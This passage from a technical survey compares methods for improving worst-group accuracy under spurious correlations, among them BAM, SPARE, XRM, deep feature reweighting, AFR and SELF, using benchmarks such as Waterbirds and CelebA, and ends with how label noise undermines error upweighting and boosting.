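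Generalized cross-entropy also shrinks the gradients from hard examples, but by a fixed formula, whereas BAM's offsets build up during training. Under plain gradient descent, the offsets change the combined scores at a rate proportional to $\lambda^2$, so doubling $\lambda$ makes them fit the labels four times as fast. On Waterbirds, the offsets of majority images stayed near zero, while those of minority images grew towards the correct class. Li and colleagues saw this pattern with every value of $\lambda$ they tried between 0.5 and 100.

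BAM had higher worst-group accuracy than JTT in the same runs, by 2.4 points on Waterbirds (89.2%) and 4.8 points on CelebA (83.5%). Its average accuracy was also higher on Waterbirds (91.4% compared with 89.9%), but 3.3 points lower on CelebA, so it was less accurate on the common groups there.

The offsets make the length of the first round much less important. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

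| Coefficient $\lambda$ | 80 epochs | 100 epochs | 120 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no offsets) | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

A large coefficient makes accuracy more stable but does not give the highest accuracy. With the best length for each coefficient, accuracy was 87.1% without offsets, 89.9% with $\lambda=0.5$ and 88.6% with $\lambda=100$. A wide range of upweight factors also worked well. Every value from 70 to 180 gave between 88.4% and 90.1%, while a factor of 20 gave only 80.1%.

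Some of BAM's advantage comes from the second round. When Li and colleagues used the same error sets but trained a new network in that round, accuracy was lower for every length of the first round. They do not report the precision or recall of the error sets, so how much the offsets improved the sets is unclear.

On CelebA, BAM did worse than *Correct-N-Contrast*, a 2022 method by Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues that mainly changes the second stage. According to Li and colleagues, it infers groups by clustering the outputs of an ordinary first model. Instead of upweighting, it then uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal features to examples that belong together and different features to examples that do not. Correct-N-Contrast reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA when tuned on a validation set with group labels. On CelebA,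 its worst-group accuracy was 5.3 points above BAM's, and its average accuracy was also higher (89.9% compared with 88.0%). Li and colleagues suggest that combining BAM's first stage with Correct-N-Contrast's second stage might do better, but they did not test it.

### Clustering the outputs of a very early model

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, separate the groups within the first few epochs. They justify this with a mathematical model in which each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a shortcut feature $v_s$ and random noise. Early in training, a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear one. After $t$ steps, the two features contribute to its output roughly in proportion to

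$$\text{core: }\;\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\,t,\qquad \text{shortcut: }\;\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\,t,$$

where $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the shortcut feature in that class and in the other class.

For landbirds and land backgrounds in Waterbirds, the two fractions are $3{,}682/4{,}795=0.77$ and $(3{,}498-56)/4{,}795=0.72$. The shortcut's fraction never exceeds the core feature's, because $n_{c,s}$ is at most $n_c$. So in this model, no matter how closely a shortcut follows the label, it can dominate the early output only if its signal is stronger than the core feature's.

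If the signal is strong enough, the outputs for majority examples move quickly towards the correct class. Minority examples share their shortcut feature with the other class's majority, which pulls their outputs towards that class. Yang, Gan and colleagues prove that if the majority groups are much larger than the minority groups, this difference separates nearly all of the examples with high probability.

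They also show why the network may not learn the core feature of the majority later. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ be the noise-to-size ratios of the shortcut and core features. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are small, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the output for a majority example. If $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, this bound is about 0.14, while the target is 1.

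Their method, SPARE ("separate early and resample"), applies the first result:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for an epoch or two.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's output.
3. Train with each example sampled at a rate based on the inverse of its cluster's size.

If the clusters matched the true groups in Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would appear about 19 times as often as each waterbird on water. Each landbird on water would also appear about 19 times as often as each landbird on land.

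Clustering within classes avoids a weakness of JTT's error set. JTT's first model on CelebA misclassified about half of all blond people because it was biased towards the more common class. This bias shifts the outputs for all blond people in the same direction, so it should have little effect on how they cluster. The clusters can therefore be useful even when an early model misclassifies a whole class.

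In an experiment on Colored MNIST, a small network's output depended almost entirely on color until the second epoch, and the images of each digit formed clusters by color. The accuracy claims are harder to judge. The abstract reports worst-group accuracy up to 21.1% higher than the best earlier methods, while the introduction gives a figure of up to 42.9%. Both are best cases, so they are weak evidence of the typical gain. Yang, Gan and colleagues also report that SPARE is up to 12 times faster and can run without a validation set with group labels. On Restricted ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs with no previously known shortcut, they report minority-group accuracy up to 23.2% higher than with other ways of inferring groups.

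### Mistakes on the other half of the data

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, deal with memorization by testing networks on examples they have not trained on. XRM (cross-risk minimization) randomly splits the training set in half and trains one network on each half. A network can memorize the waterbirds on land in its own half, but it can classify those in the other half correctly only if it has learned something that generalizes.

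Held-out mistakes alone would not separate the groups well. An ordinary network classifies about 60% of the worst group in Waterbirds correctly even on new images, so more than half of those examples would not count as mistakes. XRM therefore makes both networks rely more on the shortcut by changing the training labels. When the network that has not trained on an example predicts some class with probability $p$, the example's label changes to that class with probability

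$$\Big(p-\frac1C\Big)\frac{C}{C-1},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, this equals $2p-1$. Suppose one network has a waterbird on land in its half, and the other predicts "landbird" for it with a probability of 0.9. The label changes to "landbird" with a probability of 0.8, and the first network then learns from yet another land background labeled "landbird". A prediction with $p=0.5$ never changes a label, so random guessing at the start of training does little damage. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the process to an echo chamber.

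After training, XRM marks every example that at least one of the two networks misclassifies according to its original label. Marked and unmarked examples in each class become separate groups, so two classes give four groups. Any method that needs group labels, such as group DRO, can use these groups. Neither network has trained on the validation set, so XRM can also divide that set into groups, which can be used to choose the final model's settings without human group labels.

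For the first-stage networks, Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that leave the most labels changed at the end of training, because each change is a confident mistake on a held-out example. This assumes that most such mistakes come from the shortcut. Settings that produced confident mistakes for another reason would also score well.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, for the inferred groups and the true ones. In the classes column, each class counts as one group.

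| Dataset | Group DRO, classes | Group DRO, XRM groups | Group DRO, true groups | Reweighting, XRM groups | Reweighting, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 88.1% | 86.5% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 88.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 73.4% |

With group DRO, the inferred groups do about as well as the true ones, averaging 80.4% compared with 80.5%. But the result depends on the method used in the second stage. On Waterbirds, the inferred groups do 5.3 points worse than the true ones with reweighting and 9.4 points worse with subsampling. On CivilComments, subsampling reaches only 44.6% with the inferred groups, compared with 71.1% with the true ones. Group DRO adjusts the weights according to each group's loss, which may make it less sensitive to errors in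 the inferred groups.

Inferred groups can also work better than the supplied ones. On a version of Colored MNIST, group DRO scored 10.1% with the dataset's human-defined groups and 69.7% with XRM's. Pezeshki and colleagues report that XRM perfectly identified that dataset's minority-color digits. The first stage takes about as much computing time as one ordinary training run.

### Signals proposed in 2025 and 2026

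Two recent methods look at a network's internal features instead of its mistakes. *Let Samples Speak* computes the average feature vector of each class in an ordinary trained network. It assigns an example to the minority if the example lies closer to another class's average than to its own. In a simplified model with two classes, this separates the groups exactly if

$$B^2(2\rho-1)>1,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of bias-aligned examples and $B$ is the strength of the shortcut relative to the core feature. At $\rho=0.95$, the shortcut has to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature. At $\rho=0.6$, it has to be more than twice as strong, which fits the paper's warning that the method may not work for weaker biases.

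The method then learns to scale down the features that differ between the two parts of a class, and fits a new classifier on equal numbers of majority and minority examples. Without group labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. When the scaling was learned from random groups instead of the discovered ones, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 74.0%, so the division into groups matters.

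Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, also compare each example with the class averages, which they call prototypes. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other's:

$$s(x;y)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_y\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_{1-y}\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_y$ is the prototype of class $y$, and the two classes are 0 and 1. After a few epochs of ordinary training, the method splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with a penalty on differences in loss between the halves.

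A median split needs no tuning, but it has low precision when conflicting examples are rare. Even if the low-margin half of Waterbirds contained all 240 conflicting images, they would make up only 10% of it. The 68% precision that Wang and colleagues report must therefore come from a set with many more conflicting examples, such as the test images in their illustration. Recall is high, though, since their balanced accuracy of 0.74 on the training images implies that about 95% of the conflicting ones fall in the low-margin half.

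ProME then fits a new last layer on validation data with group labels, so its final scores of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA are little evidence of how much the margins help. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage on Waterbirds. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the new layer was fitted, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The version that split the examples by loss rather than margin did best both before and after.

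A third signal is the network's uncertainty. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, train the last layer to output an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. The probability of class $k$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1).$$

If the evidence for two classes is 3 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.67 and the uncertainty is 0.33. If the evidence is 39 and 19, the probability is the same but the uncertainty is only 0.03. The measure therefore distinguishes a close prediction based on much evidence from one based on little.

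The second stage retrains the last layer, sampling the classes equally often. Ye and colleagues write that this stage upweights misclassified examples in proportion to their uncertainty, but their published formula gives correctly classified examples a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of $u$, which is at most 1. As printed, the formula gives errors less weight, so it cannot explain the results in the way the text suggests.

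Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, with settings chosen by worst-class accuracy. The data used for retraining could explain much of the Waterbirds result. Ye and colleagues retrain on half of the validation set, where each class is split evenly between backgrounds, so sampling the classes equally balances all four groups without group labels. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, and accuracy there is 3.9 points below that of a last-layer method that uses group labels. On Waterbirds, the gap is 0.7 points.

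Unlike SPARE, Kumar's blur test, mentioned earlier, is applied after training has finished. The reasoning is that a converged network classifies majority images by a shared rule but fits minority images one by one, so its predictions on minority images are fragile. Blurring the training images over about a tenth of their width changed the predicted class for 71% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land, but only 7% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

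Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. Blurring may also work for a simpler reason than fragile memorization. It removes fine details of the bird but leaves the color and layout of the background, so the network may rely on the background instead. If so, the test would work less well for fine-detail shortcuts, such as texture.

### Signals, timing and labels

The table compares the methods with JTT. All of them use class labels, so the last column covers only group labels.

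| Method | Signal | When it is read | Group labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Misclassified training examples | After a short first round | Validation set, for tuning |
| BAM | Misclassified examples once the offsets are removed | After a first round of flexible length | Validation set, for tuning; optional |
| SPARE | Clusters of outputs within each class | In the first few epochs | None |
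| XRM | Mistakes by either of two networks trained on separate halves | After both networks converge | None |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Clusters of outputs | After the first model's training | Validation set, for tuning |
| *Let Samples Speak* | Distance to the class averages | After ordinary training | None |
| ProME | Similarity to the class prototypes | After a few epochs of ordinary training | Validation set, for fitting the last layer and tuning |
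| Evidential Alignment | Errors and uncertainty | After ordinary training and a refit of the last layer | None |
| Kumar's blur test | Predictions that change under blur | After convergence | None |

*Let Samples Speak*, Evidential Alignment and ProME fit part of the classifier on validation data, so scores from different rows do not fairly rank the signals. These three methods reach 91% to 93% on Waterbirds, compared with 88% to 89% for BAM, XRM and Correct-N-Contrast. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much the choice of data can matter. They fitted the last layer of one trained network on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where even the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference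 was only 1.8 points.

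## Correcting only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each class. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for an input $x$, the score for class $c$ is

$$z_c(x)=w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c,$$

where $w_c$ contains one weight per feature and $b_c$ is a constant. A network may misclassify waterbirds on land because its features do not describe the bird, or because they do but the weights favor the background. If only the weights are at fault, refitting the last layer should be enough, and there is no need to train a second network as JTT does.

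### Features that the network learns but underuses

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the usual image network on several versions of Waterbirds to find out what the features contain. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

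| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land. It did very badly on the worst group of ordinary images, but on images with grey backgrounds it did almost as well as a network trained on such images. It could recognize the birds, but in ordinary images the background influenced its predictions more than the birds did.

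These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have already learned many features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image was the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom image contained the core feature, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit predicted the label in every training example, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new linear classifier, fitted to the network's features on group-balanced data, still distinguished coats from dresses with high accuracy.

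Correcting only the last layer did not work as well for cars and trucks, the hardest pair, unless at least 1% of the training examples broke the shortcut. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar limit on another dataset that combines digits and photographs, in which every training example followed the shortcut. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well below the baseline of 87.75%.

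### Deep feature reweighting

The method that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this finding is *deep feature reweighting* (DFR):

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Take the validation set, keep every example of its smallest group, and draw equally many from each other group.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
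4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

Each Waterbirds draw contains only $4\times133=532$ images. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. Group DRO scored between 1.5 points lower and 3 points higher. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that the scores are similar because Group DRO's own gains come largely from better last-layer weights, not from better core features.

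DFR uses the validation group labels to fit the classifier, whereas JTT uses them only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should train on them.

New weights cannot restore information that the features lack. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM learns the core features well only if they predict the label with much less noise than the shortcut does. Useful information can also be lost before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) refits the classifier on features selected from all layers and reports significant gains on several standard datasets. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), DFR also assumes that the network learns its features independently. If one feature responded to both the bird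 and the background, no single weight could strengthen one and weaken the other.

### Automatic feature reweighting

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) replaced DFR's group labels with the first model's predictions. Its method, AFR, trains a network to convergence on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%. The network cannot have memorized these held-out examples, so the first round of training doesn't have to stop early.

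If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of held-out example $i$, the weight of that example is

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. With $\gamma=0$, the weights only balance the classes. A larger $\gamma$ shifts weight towards badly predicted examples. AFR computes the weights once and then minimizes

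$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;w)+\lambda\,\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat w$ is the original last layer and $w$ the new one. The second term, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps the new layer close to the old one. This limits the damage to the majority groups and makes it harder to overfit a small held-out set.

Suppose the held-out set contains 20 landbirds, 19 on land with $\hat p=0.95$ and one on water with $\hat p=0.10$. With $\gamma=4.4$, the landbird on water gets $e^{4.4\times0.85}\approx42$ times the weight of each of the others, so its share of the class's weight rises from 5% to 69%. For a waterbird on land with $\hat p=0.10$, the class factor, about 3.3 on Waterbirds, would also multiply the weight. It would get about 140 times the weight of a typical landbird on land, compared with 100 times in JTT.

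Real minority examples vary more, and the network predicts many of them well, so the same $\gamma$ overshoots less. It gave each of the four groups in the Waterbirds held-out data between 15% and 31% of the weight.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. Qiu and colleagues took most of the other methods' results from earlier papers. They also added the task of detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two collections, where the shortcut is which collection an X-ray came from. ERM's worst-group accuracy on this task was only 4.4%.

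| Dataset | JTT | AFR | DFR (trains on group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% (93.3%) | 90.4% (94.2%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 81.1% (88.0%) | 82.0% (91.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% (78.6%) | 73.4% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.7% (89.8%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |
| Chest X-rays | 52.3% (64.2%) | 56.0% (70.1%) | 59.8% (64.2%) |

AFR clearly beats JTT on worst-group accuracy only on Waterbirds. On CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, their worst-group accuracies are within a point of each other, though AFR has higher average accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI.

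The saving in computing time is much larger. On average, AFR added 6% to the time of ordinary training, while JTT added 205%. JTT has two training rounds but takes about three times as long as ERM, because the strong penalty slows the first round and the repeated examples lengthen the second. With AFR, trying another value of $\gamma$ takes less than a minute because the network's features for each example stay the same.

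Qiu and colleagues still used group labels to tune $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the stopping point, but needed only a few. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly its full gain with five group-labeled validation images, while DFR overfitted the same five images and did worse than ERM.

AFR cannot balance the groups in CelebA. Blond women have the second-lowest accuracy and are about 16 times as common as blond men in the training data, so they receive most of the extra weight. Blond men get too little weight with $\gamma=0$, while accuracy on non-blond people drops with $\gamma=4$.

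A better formula would not solve this. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the first model's predictions and the class labels, and it also failed to balance CelebA. Refitting on the same held-out data with weights based on the true groups reached 86%. The four-point gap is therefore due to the predictions containing too little information about the groups, which also limits JTT.

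### Class-balanced last-layer retraining

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues tested how much class labels alone can improve worst-group accuracy. Their *class-balanced last-layer retraining* samples the classes equally often and ignores the model's predictions, much like AFR with $\gamma=0$. The table gives worst-group accuracy for different data sources. CivilComments has four groups here, so its figures are not comparable with those above.

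| Data for refitting the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (class-balanced ERM on the training set) | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Training examples the network has already seen | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Examples held out of the training set | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |
| Half of the validation set | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
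| Half of the validation set, balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Refitting on examples the network had already seen made almost no difference. Refitting on held-out examples helped on three of the four datasets, although they came from the same unbalanced training set. LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" because it needs no extra data or labels. But the third row shows the best result from four ways of splitting the data. When they held out 5% of the training set, the Waterbirds score was 72.4%, no better than ERM.

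The 92.6% on Waterbirds is mostly due to the validation set's even split of backgrounds. Refitting on that validation set gave 88.0% even without class balancing. On CelebA, where the validation set is as unbalanced as the training set, refitting without class balancing gave only 41.9%. Class balancing added about 32 points on CelebA, and group balancing added another 13.

AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds using only held-out training images, about 11 of which would be waterbirds on land. Class balancing reached 77.4% with the same kind of data. The experiments differ in other ways, but the 13-point gap suggests that AFR's predictions identify the minority images in Waterbirds.

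### Selecting points by error or disagreement

To get closer to group balance without group labels, LaBonte and colleagues developed *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF). It scores every held-out point and keeps the 20, 100 or 500 with the highest scores. It then adjusts the last layer on those points with the classes balanced, starting from the existing weights. They compared several ways to score a point:

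- **Misclassification** uses the final model's loss on the point.
- **Early-stop misclassification** uses the loss of a version saved 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training. This is the closest to JTT.
- **Early-stop disagreement** measures how much the final and early models' class probabilities differ.
- **Dropout disagreement** compares the final model's probabilities with those it gives when some of its last-layer features are randomly switched off.

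Disagreement does not depend on the correct answer, so only the selected points need labels. As a baseline, LaBonte and colleagues also selected points at random. The last column is the average of the four worst-group accuracies.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% ± 1.9 | 80.2% ± 6.4 | 80.5% ± 1.6 | 65.0% ± 4.0 | 79.2% |
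| Misclassification | 92.6% ± 0.8 | 83.0% ± 6.1 | 62.7% ± 4.6 | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 77.6% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 92.2% ± 0.7 | 80.4% ± 3.9 | 65.8% ± 7.6 | 73.3% ± 1.2 | 77.9% |
| Dropout disagreement | 92.3% ± 0.5 | 85.7% ± 1.6 | 69.9% ± 5.2 | 68.7% ± 3.4 | 79.2% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 93.0% ± 0.3 | 83.9% ± 0.9 | 79.1% ± 2.1 | 70.7% ± 2.5 | 81.7% |

Random selection does better on average than either way of selecting by error. Only early-stop disagreement clearly beats random selection, though not on CivilComments. On CelebA, random selection also beats retraining on the whole held-out set (80.2% compared with 73.7%). Part of SELF's advantage over class-balanced retraining may therefore come from small adjustments to the existing weights, or from tuning with group labels, which class-balanced retraining did not use.

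### The reversal on CivilComments

Early-stop disagreement beats the two error-based methods by 13 to 16 points on CivilComments but trails them by 1.5 and 2.6 points on MultiNLI.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the CivilComments result to a fall in worst-group accuracy during ordinary training, contrary to JTT's assumption. If the early model relies on the shortcut less than the final model does, its mistakes are a poor predictor of where the final model fails.

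Disagreement does not require knowing which model relies on the shortcut more. LaBonte and colleagues show this for a simplified model whose score is $\alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}+\beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}$ plus the contribution of irrelevant features. The final and early versions have the same features and the same total weight $\alpha+\beta$, but divide it differently. If their shortcut weights are $\beta$ and $\beta'$, their scores differ by

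$$(\beta-\beta')\,(\phi_{\text{sp}}-\phi_{\text{core}}).$$

In the difference between the two models' scores, the two features partly cancel on a majority example, where they have the same sign, and add up on a minority example, where they have opposite signs. With $\phi_{\text{core}}=1$, $\phi_{\text{sp}}=\pm0.8$ and a weight difference of 0.2, the scores differ by 0.04 on the majority example and 0.36 on the minority one. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of the difference.

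But the selected points do not fit this explanation well. Toxic comments that mention an identity, the worst group, made up 7% of the held-out data. They were 51% of the points selected by misclassification, 37% of those selected by early-stop misclassification and 24% of those selected by early-stop disagreement. With both misclassification methods, the worst group's share was above the 25% that balance would require. The lowest score also comes from the final model's errors, which a misleading early model should not affect.

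The last layer may also be unable to learn the selected points. After finetuning, accuracy on those points was 0.4% when they were selected by misclassification and 1.1% when selected by early-stop misclassification, compared with 58.1% for early-stop disagreement and 91.1% for random selection. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the model cannot fit the misclassified points without changing its features.

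When the features are fixed, inputs with similar features must get similar scores. A toxic or harmless comment with a very high loss has features typical of the opposite class. To classify such comments correctly, the last layer would have to reverse much of what it has learned, which would ruin its accuracy on ordinary comments. JTT avoids this problem because its second round trains the whole network and keeps all the other examples in the training set.

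Poor fit does not always lower worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, the two error-based methods had the highest worst-group accuracy, even though their accuracy on the selected points was 0.2% and 0.0%. Each figure comes from the run with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and tuning may have favored runs that barely changed the last layer. The low figures therefore show that those runs did not fit the selected points, but a linear layer might still be able to.

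Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. They argue that because toxic comments are rare, balancing the classes leaves misclassification SELF with a very small error set. Their method, RAD-UW, fits a linear model to the network's features with a penalty strong enough that the model should use only the shortcut. It then refits the last layer on all the held-out data, giving extra weight to the examples that the linear model misclassified.

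RAD-UW reached 81.6% on CivilComments, so errors can be a useful signal there. But accuracy fell to 51.2% when the penalty on the first linear model shrank all weights instead of setting many to zero. Stromberg and colleagues also could not reproduce misclassification SELF's high score on MultiNLI, so the reversal between the two datasets may be less firm than it appears in the table.

### Why refitting works

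It remained unclear why refitting the last layer on held-out data should help if those data are as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues tested one possible explanation in 2025. During long training, the features of all examples in a class can collapse towards the class average, which the majority dominates. Held-out examples would not collapse like this, so a new last layer might find a fairer boundary, as far as possible from the examples of both classes.

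The evidence did not support this. The features had not collapsed on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. The refitted layer was still far from the predicted boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's distance from the boundary was only weakly related to its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then separately varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in the training and held-out data from 0.05 to 1. Refitting clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data had the better ratio, and it did harm when they had the worse one. For a given ratio, refitting the last layer and training a whole network gave similar worst-group accuracy, with the closest match on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

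On this account, the "free lunch" comes mostly from better balance. LaBonte and colleagues had compared refitting with networks trained by sampling the rare class more often, which itself lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Without class balancing at either stage, refitting brought no clear gain on any dataset. AFR's weights and SELF's selection would then work because they make the held-out data more balanced. Last-layer retraining is still useful because it can repair a network trained with poor balance using a small amount of data.

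Group balance does not explain every result. On CelebA, 2% of the points selected by early-stop disagreement were blond men, compared with 25% of those selected by misclassification, but the two methods reached almost the same worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues accept that the particular points selected may matter in some cases.

They also leave open how better-balanced data change the way the last layer uses core and shortcut features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) gives a partial answer, reporting that refitting reduces reliance on the part of the network that computes the shortcut. There is still no substantial theoretical explanation for why ordinary training learns the core features at all when the shortcut already fits most of the data.

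## Mislabeled examples in the error set

Methods that select examples by error treat a disagreement between the model and the label as the model's mistake, but sometimes the label is wrong. If a landbird on land is mislabeled as a waterbird, any sensible first model will predict "landbird", so the image enters the error set even though it belongs to the largest group.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 200 belong to the minority group. The first model misclassifies 180 of these 200 and predicts the true class of every majority example, but 196 of the majority examples (2%) are mislabeled. These also enter the error set, so fewer than half of its 376 examples come from the minority group.

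With an upweight factor of 50, the mislabeled examples have a total weight of 9,800, compared with 9,604 for the correctly labeled majority examples and 9,020 for the minority. For a typical majority example, the wrong class has slightly more weight than the right one, so a model that cannot memorize individual examples would minimize the weighted loss by predicting the wrong class.

More generally, if a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and the first model disagrees with all of them, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones in the majority when

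$$\lambda>\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

This threshold is 49 at 2% label noise, 9 at 10% and 4 at 20%. Liu and colleagues chose upweight factors of 100 and 50 for the two image datasets.

A first model that relies only on the shortcut also puts mislabeled examples in the error set. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 350 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird", compared with about 50 correctly labeled waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would predict "landbird" for both groups, so both would be in the error set.

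High noise rates occur in practice. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found up to 40% of labels were wrong in image datasets annotated by people.

### Boosting with noisy labels

Researchers noticed that mislabeled examples cause problems in boosting long before anyone upweighted errors to improve minority-group performance. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) cites several experiments, including Dietterich's from 2000, in which AdaBoost did poorly on noisy data. The usual explanation is that its weights grow exponentially. A mislabeled example is likely to be misclassified repeatedly, and if every classifier has an error of 0.3, an example that ten in a row misclassify ends up with about 4,800 times the weight of one that all ten get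 right.

Later boosting algorithms used gentler weights, partly to fix this. Long and Servedio prove that gentler weights are not enough for a broad class of algorithms. These algorithms build a weighted vote $F(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j h_j(x)$ of base classifiers $h_j$ and choose the voting weights $\alpha_j$ to minimize

$$\sum_i \phi\big(y_i F(x_i)\big),$$

where the labels $y_i$ are $-1$ or $+1$. The function $\phi$ must be convex and never increase, have a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and approach zero for large inputs. AdaBoost uses $\phi(z)=e^{-z}$.

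The theorem holds for every such $\phi$ and every noise rate $\eta$ between 0 and 1/2, where noise flips each label independently with probability $\eta$. For each choice of $\phi$ and $\eta$, there is a set of four examples that some weighted vote classifies perfectly, but the algorithm gets two of them wrong when it trains on noisy labels. Stopping after fewer rounds does not prevent this. Limiting the total size of the voting weights does not help either, because other datasets then bring the error as close to one half as desired.

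The construction uses two base classifiers, which output an example's coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. All four examples are positive, so a vote that uses only $x_1$ gets them all right. The table shows the examples' positions for a small constant $\gamma$. The last column gives the scores $F(x)$ that minimize AdaBoost's objective with $\gamma=0.05$ and 10% noise, calculated here as an illustration.

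| Example | Copies | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | $(1,0)$ | 1.27 |
| Puller | 1 | $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ | 0.57 |
| Penalizer | 2 | $(\gamma,-\gamma)$ | −0.04 |

Noise gives a tenth of each example's copies a negative label. For the large-margin example, the loss on these copies becomes very large as $\alpha_1$ grows, so $\alpha_1$ stays at about 1.27. The other examples are so close to the origin that this weight alone gives them scores of only 0.06, which leaves their loss high. Raising $\alpha_2$ raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's. The loss is lowest at $\alpha_2\approx2.01$, where both penalizers have negative scores and the vote misclassifies them.

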